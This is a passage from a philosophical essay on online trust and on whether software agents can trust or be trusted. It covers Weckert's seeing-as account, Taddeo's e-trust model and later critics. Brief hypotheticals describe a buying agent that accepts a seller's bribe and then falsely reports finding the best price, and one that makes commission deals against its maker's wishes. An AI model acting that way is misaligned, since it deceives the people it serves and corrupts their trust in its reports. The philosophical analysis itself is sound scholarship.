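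Guarantees change the buyer's decision. Suppose the website promises to refund all but £40 of the price if the accordion never comes. The buyer now risks £40 to gain £200, so buying makes sense if the chance of delivery is above one in six, even if she thinks the seller is probably a crook. In that case, by Pettit's standard, she is relying only on the website, not on the seller. De Laat accepts this and says that when people trade often enough with such guarantees, trading becomes a routine with hardly any sense of risk, and the problem of trust mostly disappears.

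In Turilli and colleagues' terms, the guarantee gives her assurance rather than trust. They take this distinction from the social psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Masako Kikuchi, for whom trust rests on a judgement of the trustee's trustworthiness and assurance rests on knowing his incentives. Yamagishi and Kikuchi surveyed Japanese and American citizens and found more trust among the Americans. They explained that people in Japan's more tightly ordered society count on unfair behaviour being punished, and so have less need to judge each other's character. Turilli and colleagues conclude that a loosely ordered place like the internet often lacks assurance, but that trust can grow there because people have to learn whom to deal with.

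But this distinction causes trouble for their own best example, seller ratings. A rating is a record of what the seller has done, and it is also a threat, because a bad one would lose him business. A buyer who relies on the record is judging the seller, while one who relies on the threat has assurance. The ratings alone don't show whether a seller is honest or only behaving well for the sake of his ratings. De Laat notes that newcomers have to build a reputation by selling cheap things first. A swindler could do the same, then take payment for several expensive items and disappear.

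One way to separate trust from assurance is to imagine the seller's last sale before he closes his account for good, when the guarantee has lapsed and ratings can no longer hurt him. A buyer who would no longer send him money was relying on the incentives. If she would still send it because ten years of comments have led her to see him as honest, she trusts him and has some grounds for it. The comments probably help her more than the score does, because they can describe things the system didn't make him do, such as ringing to ask about a good time for delivery or refunding some postage without being asked.

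Whether de Laat and Turilli and colleagues defend trust or only well-informed reliance therefore depends on which objection they are answering. De Laat's answer to Pettit is stronger than it might seem, because Pettit counts prudence as a form of trustworthiness. A seller who sends the accordion for the sake of future business is prudent, and a long record of sales is fair evidence of that. De Laat also argues that secondary trust is involved, because traders want other people's esteem. This is less convincing for markets, where esteem takes the form of ratings that are worth money.

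Turilli and colleagues prove less. They treat someone's trustworthiness as the probability that he will behave as expected, and on their account a buyer trusts a seller when she leaves a task to him and doesn't supervise him. Most people rely on their washing machines in the same way, and Pettit never denied that the internet could support this kind of reliance. The example of the rice traders is more persuasive than the definition, because by the time the buyer stops checking the sacks, he seems to have formed an opinion of the man who fills them.

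### Confiding in strangers

Less may seem to be at stake in a chat group than in a sale, because nobody in the group has to pay in advance. Pettit makes a similar point about personas. He thinks trust between personas tends to put only psychological goods at risk, whereas real people can risk a whole fortune by trusting each other. This is fair enough for small talk among people using invented names. If someone on a film forum falsely claimed to be a retired projectionist, the others have lost very little.

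The support groups that de Laat describes involve different risks from online sales. In the 1980s, parents of sick children, including a seven-year-old with leukaemia, wrote almost daily to strangers in an early online community called the WELL, and received both sympathy and medical advice. A parent who acts on bad advice, or whose confidences someone passes on, can lose more than the price of an accordion, and escrow can't protect against either harm because it only holds payment until the other side has met its obligations.

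These groups are also better evidence of trust than eBay is, because they have few guarantees and usually no ratings. De Laat thinks they work by a variant of Pettit's secondary trust. A mother who writes to a whole mailing list doesn't tell any one reader that she thinks well of him, so no one has reason to find her message foolish. She shows only that she believes someone will respond decently, and whoever replies has volunteered to be that person. This answers Pettit's objection well, but it explains less well why she should feel safe with all the readers who don't reply.

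De Laat also cites a 1999 study by Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Dorothy Leidner, in which students from around the world who had never met had to build a website together. In about half of the teams, members acted from the start as though they trusted each other, volunteering for tasks and answering messages promptly and in substance, and their trust grew. Teams that started without trust almost never developed it. De Laat describes the successful students as assuming trust rather than inferring it from evidence. Weckert distinguishes acting as if someone is trustworthy from seeing them as trustworthy. A student could act as if teammates were trustworthy because it was a sensible policy, while privately expecting them to let the team down. But the successful students wrote that they felt "like friends, not just teammates", which suggests that some of them had come to see each other as trustworthy.

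### From whether to how

In 2010 Weckert returned to the subject in his comments on Ess (2010), *Trust and new communication technologies*. Ess had surveyed failures of trust online and set out objections from thinkers who hold that people know the world through their bodies. He then gave three arguments for online trust and three vicious circles that work against it. Weckert observed that earlier writers had asked whether online trust was possible at all, while later ones such as Ess were more concerned with how the new technologies influence trust in general. Turilli and colleagues, however, were still arguing about the earlier question in 2010.

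Weckert agreed with Ess that the central issue was affordance, or what a technology makes possible or easy for people to do. This fits his account of trust, because a website's design affects how its users see each other. A site that prints buyers' comments in full lets a newcomer form an impression of the seller as a person, while one that shows only a score of 98.7 per cent encourages her to work out the odds. Both sites may report the same sales and be equally safe for a buyer, but she is more likely to trust someone on the first.

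The newer question also allows for cases in which trust is unwelcome. Weckert cites studies of online hate groups and of adult internet users with a sexual interest in children. Technology that helps the parents of sick children find and trust each other can also help these people find and trust each other.

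## Whether software agents can be trusted or can trust

Some software agents buy things for people. In 2010 Taddeo gave the example of refrigerators that shop online for food, and other programs can compare sellers, bargain with them and pay. A café owner who leaves her coffee orders to such a program relies on it. Weckert considered whether people can also trust one in *Trusting Software Agents*, his chapter in *Trust and Virtual Worlds* (2011), which Charles Ess edited with the Norwegian philosopher May Thorseth. This account of Weckert's argument relies on a brief later summary by Ess, which cites a 2011 work by Weckert that is almost certainly this chapter.

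A person might see a program as trustworthy, a program might deserve to be seen that way, and a program might itself trust someone. The seeing-as account treats these possibilities differently. The implications for each are inferred from the account, and Weckert is not known to have written them himself.

### How much choice a trustee needs

Weckert holds that a trustee must be able to choose whether to honour trust, so people cannot trust a ladder in his sense. But Ess reports that Weckert also claims some devices have, or eventually will have, enough human-like autonomy for people's relationships with them to count as trust. A sufficiently autonomous system could choose whether to honour that trust.

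The café owner's program chooses between coffee sellers, but that isn't a choice about whether to honour her trust. If it picks a bad seller because of a fault in its ranking, it has failed her in the way that the jammed feeder failed the cat's owner. It would look much more like betrayal if the program accepted a seller's offer of a good review in return for the order, then reported that it had found the best price. Weckert's argument seems to require a program that could deceive her like this but doesn't, and independence in shopping is not enough to show that a program is of that kind.

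Ess doubts that any program has full human autonomy, which he distinguishes from a more limited "artificial autonomy". He points to widespread scepticism that computation can reproduce consciousness or real emotion. His own argument is that machines probably can't reproduce *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which Ess understands as the ability to judge which norms apply in a particular situation when no rule settles it. If they can't, a program can't choose to trust a person or to honour that person's trust, because the choice involves judging whether the person is trustworthy.

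This argument works better against the claim that programs can trust than against the claim that people can trust programs. A trustor has to form a view of the trustee, but the neighbour with the key can look after the cat without forming a view of its owner's character. He needs practical wisdom only when something unexpected happens, such as the cat falling ill and the vet charging £900. A buying program faces similar but smaller problems, such as whether to accept decaffeinated beans when the usual ones run out. Programs that run on large language models now handle many such cases, often sensibly. Ess could reply that sensible results don't prove practical wisdom, but he would then have to explain what else the café owner needs from the program before she can trust it to buy her coffee.

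### Seeing a program as trustworthy

After six months of good orders, the café owner stops reading the program's weekly reports. When a delivery comes up short, she blames the seller. When the program changes suppliers without explanation, she assumes it found a better price. She is treating the program much as Anna treated Tom, and on the seeing-as account nothing psychological prevents this. In fact, people are prone to it. *In AI We Trust* (2020), which argues against treating AI as something to trust, starts from the tendency to see human qualities in AI.

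The harder question is whether her attitude counts as trust if the program can't choose. Weckert's condition could require that the trustee actually be able to choose, in which case she only thinks she trusts the program. Or it could require only that she see the program as able to choose. Then she does trust it, but makes the same kind of mistake as the walker who sees a post as a man.

Ess's summary favours an actual ability to choose, because it makes the matter depend on how autonomous the device is. The seeing-as account fits better with a merely apparent ability. It also avoids the odd result that the café owner would have to settle a difficult question about machine autonomy before she knew whether she trusted her own software. People are usually fairly sure whether they trust someone, even when they are wrong about whether he deserves it.

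If appearance is enough, though, a designer can produce trust without improving anything. Ess discusses robots that imitate human signals of emotion, such as nods, gazes and tones of voice, and cites the philosopher John Sullins, who calls this a profoundly unethical trick. The café owner's program could start writing "Leave it with me!" under every order while choosing sellers the same way as before. She might well come to see it as more trustworthy without having any better reason to.

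### Deserving trust

O'Hara defines a trustworthy agent as one that does what it claims it will do, and by that definition a good buying program could already deserve trust. Definitions that require goodwill are more demanding. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) applies Karen Jones's account of trust and argues that AI systems don't appear to be suitable objects of trust if trust requires the motives she describes. Weckert's formula doesn't mention goodwill, which makes it easier for a program to meet. But he also treated trustworthiness as a moral notion, and a program could always do what it claims without having any moral qualities. On his view, it is probably much easier for a program to be seen as trustworthy than to be trustworthy.

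*Limits of trust in medical AI* also takes up a distinction from Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen, who hold that people rely on someone when they predict what he will do and trust him when they judge that he ought to do it. One way to find out whether people hold programs to this standard is to see whom they blame. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) give an example in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that asks search programs to stay out of parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary, yet a 2007 study found the file on more than 38 per cent of the sites it examined. When programs ignored the request, some owners tried to shame the people who had sent them, which suggests that the owners had relied on the programs and trusted the programmers.

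*Trust in nanotechnology* (2020), which Weckert wrote with Sadjad Soltanzadeh, takes a similar view of a simpler product, sunscreen that contains nanoparticles. Trusting the sunscreen involves at least trusting its manufacturers, the people in charge of safety checks, and the scientists who developed it and vouch for it. "At least" leaves room for trust in the sunscreen itself, but sunscreen can't choose, so Weckert's choice condition would seem to rule that out. With a software agent, there may be trust in both the product and the people behind it. If the café owner's program favours sellers who pay its maker a commission, the maker has betrayed her, however independent the program looks. If the program makes such deals against its maker's wishes, it is less clear whom she should resent.

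Grodzinsky and colleagues also focus on the people who design and deploy artificial agents. They think honesty and benevolence matter in the designer rather than in the program. They want the program to be reliable and predictable, with a stable identity and decisions that people can inspect. Identity matters because software can change abruptly, and a user who has been happy with a program for a year may be dealing with a different one after an update. They are therefore wary of programs that rewrite themselves and prefer agents that are "boringly predictable".

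This partly conflicts with Weckert's view. He needs a program with enough independence to choose, while Grodzinsky and colleagues trust a program less as its independence makes it harder to predict. A free agent can still be predictable, as when people know that an old friend won't steal from them, although he could. But they predict this from his character, and for now people have better ways of knowing a friend's character than a program's. Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, is more favourable to Weckert. He argues that trust always has to cope with some uncertainty, so some unpredictability in artificial agents doesn't prevent people from trusting them.

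### Taddeo's account of trust between programs

Taddeo sets out to explain e-trust, her term for trust in digital settings, and concentrates on programs that deal only with other programs. She assumes these programs are fully rational and asks how one would decide whether to leave a task to another. The decision depends on the other program's trustworthiness, which she measures as its past successes at that kind of task divided by all its attempts. If the result is above a threshold, the program counts as trustworthy.

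Suppose the café's buying program has to choose between two sellers' programs. Harbour has filled 970 of 1,000 coffee orders correctly (0.97), and Hill has filled 18 of 20 (0.90). The market average is 0.92. The buying program could also bid for beans at auction itself, where its success rate is 0.85. A rational agent's threshold for trust has to be higher than its own success rate, since otherwise it would accept more risk for no more gain. Taddeo also sets the threshold above the average. With a threshold of 0.95, the buying program trusts Harbour but not Hill.

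The figure of 0.97 covers only coffee orders, so Harbour might still be careless with card details. A seller with no record has no figure, so the buying program can order from it but cannot trust it yet. Taddeo compares such a pair to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who dealt with each other before they trusted each other. But the record can come from other buyers, so the café's program can trust Harbour the first time it orders.

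Taddeo distinguishes this assessment of the seller from e-trust itself, which she defines as what happens to the purchase when the buyer chooses a seller on that basis. The buyer achieves its goal with less effort because it leaves the work to the seller and doesn't supervise. In her notation, P(A, B, g) means that A purchases goods g from B, and e-trust is a property T of that relation, written T(P(A, B, g)). She calls it a second-order property because it belongs to a relation and not to the two agents.

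Her reason is that a plain relation T(A, B) would mean that the buyer trusts the seller for everything, as though trusting someone on eBay to send a parcel meant trusting him to be a good lawyer or astronaut. This shows that trust is usually trust to do something. But a relation with three places, "A trusts B to do g", avoids the absurdity just as well, so the argument doesn't show that trust must be a property of a relation. Weckert could adopt the three-place relation by saying that the café owner sees her supplier as trustworthy about coffee.

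Taddeo then measures the level of e-trust by the effort the buyer still makes. If x is the share of its resources that it uses, from 0 to 1, the level of e-trust is

y = (1 − 2x)³

The scale runs from 1 (full trust) to −1 (full distrust). If the buying program spends 10 per cent of its resources on a Harbour order, y is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If it orders from Hill anyway and spends 70 per cent on checking stock and tracking the van, y is (−0.4)³, or about −0.06, which is slight distrust. At 50 per cent, the relation is neutral.

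She allows other odd powers in place of the cube, to reflect how friendly the surroundings are. The numbers are therefore less objective than they look, because the designer has to choose the power. The same Harbour order scores 0.8 with a power of 1 and about 0.33 with a power of 5. For any one power, less effort always means more trust, so the formula can rank a program's dealings, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the power chosen.

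The success ratio has a fault too, because it ignores how long a record is. A newcomer with 20 correct orders out of 20 scores 1.0 and ranks above Harbour. A standard correction, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, puts Harbour ahead again, with 96.9 per cent to the newcomer's 95.5. Taddeo's model could easily include this correction. Her statement that high trustworthiness "guarantees" future good behaviour is harder to accept, since Harbour's program may have changed since last month.

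Effort can also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. A buying program whose checking routine has crashed uses no resources to supervise the seller, so the formula would give it the maximum value of 1. Taddeo's definition excludes this case because it requires the buyer to have chosen the seller for its trustworthiness. Measuring effort alone would not distinguish the crash from trust.

Programs that write software raise this problem in practice. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the term "agent-agent trust" whenever one AI agent relies on another's output. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several agents develop software together, each agent's output becomes the next one's input with little checking of its meaning. This meets Taddeo's requirement of delegation without much supervision. But her definition of e-trust also requires an agent to select the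 one it trusts for its good record. If an agent takes the previous agent's work only because a designer connected them in that order, it has made no such selection, and there is no e-trust between them by her definition.

### Whether a program can trust

Taddeo says that artificial agents have no mental states, feelings or emotions. Attitudes are mental states, so if trust is an attitude, as she takes Weckert to hold, her premise implies that no artificial agent can trust anyone. She avoids this conclusion by defining e-trust in terms of a record of results, a choice and saved effort, none of which she thinks requires a mind.

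Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010) object to this kind of definition in *Can we make sense of the notion of trustworthy technology?*, arguing that trust, on a purely rational-choice account, doesn't differ in principle from a judgement of reliability. The buying program's assessment of Harbour is such a judgement. Taddeo's definition also includes the effort that trust saves, but mere reliance saves effort too. Her account describes something useful that programs do, and Weckert could accept nearly all of it as an account of reliance.

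Without her premise, the seeing-as account leaves it more open whether a program can trust. Seeing the neighbour as trustworthy changed how the cat's owner interpreted the cat's thinness. A programmer could build something similar into the buying program, so that its standing view of each seller leads it to attribute a late delivery to traffic when the seller is Harbour and to carelessness when it is Hill. Whether the program would then see Harbour as trustworthy depends on whether seeing-as needs experience or only this pattern of interpretation. Weckert isn't known to have said which. If his account has a non-cognitive side, like the ease the cat's owner felt on the plane, the pattern alone is probably not enough.

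Taddeo also supposed that one knows exactly how an artificial agent decides, because its designer sets either its criteria or the rules by which it learns them. But the designers of large language models mostly know only how the models learn, not what they have learned. This weakens her reason for starting with programs, which was that their grounds for trusting would be clear, though it doesn't mean that such programs have minds.

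Grodzinsky and colleagues do not argue about what an artificial agent experiences. When they say that an agent trusts a person, they mean that its behaviour would look to an outside observer as if it rested on trust. This is a sensible policy for a software developer, but Weckert distinguished acting as if someone were trustworthy from seeing them as trustworthy, and on his account their definition covers only the first.

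### Taddeo's objection to Weckert

Taddeo complained that Weckert considers only the trustor's beliefs. She was discussing "Trust in Cyberspace", since *Trusting Software Agents* had not yet appeared. "Beliefs" is the wrong word for Weckert's view, and it doesn't fit well with her own statement a line earlier that he treats trust as an attitude. A person's attitude can differ from their beliefs, as when Ruth sees her brother as honest while believing that he will gamble away the rent.

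Taddeo's objection is right about Weckert's definition but unfair to the rest of his account. It still applies if "beliefs" is replaced with "point of view", because seeing someone as trustworthy happens on the trustor's side, and the definition alone doesn't explain why people trust or what trust does. But Weckert wrote about both. He complained that distrust creates unproductive work, which is close to Taddeo's own point that trust saves effort. He explained why people trust by borrowing Baier's idea of trust as a default. And if, as Ess reports, he held that trust needs a trustee who can choose, his account is not wholly about the trustor.

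Taddeo's own account runs into similar trouble when she extends it to people. She imagines a gullible man who picks a bank at random and lets it handle his bills because he doesn't want to think about them. To include him, she drops the objective record from her definition and requires only that the trustor "considers the trustee a trustworthy agent", with trust being the property of being advantageous to him. The first part is very close to Weckert's view, since it depends just as much on how the trustor sees things. The second part is doubtful, because if the bank is a fraud, the man trusts it and loses his savings. Taddeo could say that he still had the advantage of not worrying, but few people would call the arrangement advantageous after such a loss. Weckert's definition handles the case better because it allows trust to be mistaken.

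### Later views of trust in machines

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, criticizes both of them for starting with an individual who then decides whether to trust someone else. Weckert puts less weight on calculation, but Coeckelbergh thinks he only postpones it, because in his account people tend to see others as if they were trustworthy, act accordingly and evaluate later. Coeckelbergh thinks trust usually grows out of social relations that people are already in. In his view, robots may join these relations if they appear to use language and act freely, and people may then have "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" in them. This happens more easily in some cultures than in others.

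His emphasis on how robots appear resembles seeing-as, but he takes it from the phenomenological tradition, not Weckert. He is right that people don't usually decide to trust, but this is a weaker objection to Weckert than he supposes, because people don't usually decide how they see someone either.

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani also start from a kind of default trust, which they take from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani (2015) uses their model to argue that people can have trust relationships with artificial agents at four levels, which reflect how autonomous the agent is, how much the person risks, and whether they deal with each other directly. Tavani agrees with Weckert that autonomy matters, but treats it as one of three factors.

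*Trusting the (ro)botic other* (2016) is more cautious. People who trust a hospital, for example, may assume it has tested its robots and approach them as trustworthy, but strictly speaking they are relying on the hospital's accountability. Trust in the machines themselves carries no moral expectations. This account accurately describes how most people deal with machines in institutions, and it explains how someone can see a robot as trustworthy before it has done anything.

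Others hold that AI can only be relied on, not trusted. *In AI We Trust* objects to the relationship of trust with AI that the European Commission's expert group on AI had proposed. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that talk of trust in artificial agents is a category mistake, because people can place genuine trust only in other persons. Weckert's choice condition partly supports this view, but it does not imply that only persons can be trusted. If machines cannot be trusted because they lack choice, then a machine that could choose would be a proper object of trust, whether or not anyone called it a person. Defenders of the reliance view therefore have to identify something else that trust requires and only persons have, and goodwill is their most promising answer.

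*Keep Trusting* offers a compromise in which trust in AI and trust between people share a conceptual core but remain distinct notions. Weckert's idea of seeing the trustee as trustworthy could serve as that core, with choice and goodwill added for trust between people, though *Keep Trusting* is not known to use his idea this way.

Weckert has a small place in this debate. Taddeo, Coeckelbergh, and Buechner and Tavani all cited "Trust in Cyberspace" within about seven years of its publication, and Ess took up the argument about autonomous devices in 2020. *Trusting the (ro)botic other* lists 21 references, including works by Gambetta, Pettit and Walker, but none by Weckert. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* cites Sanford Goldberg, Bernd Lahno and Ori Freiman in its discussion of trust and reliance, but not Weckert. By contrast, Donati's *Human-AI interactions* (2024) quotes a later paper by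 Taddeo on how people trust digital technologies by delegating important tasks to them without supervision. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, philosophers were still debating in 2025 whether the word "trust" applies to AI at all.
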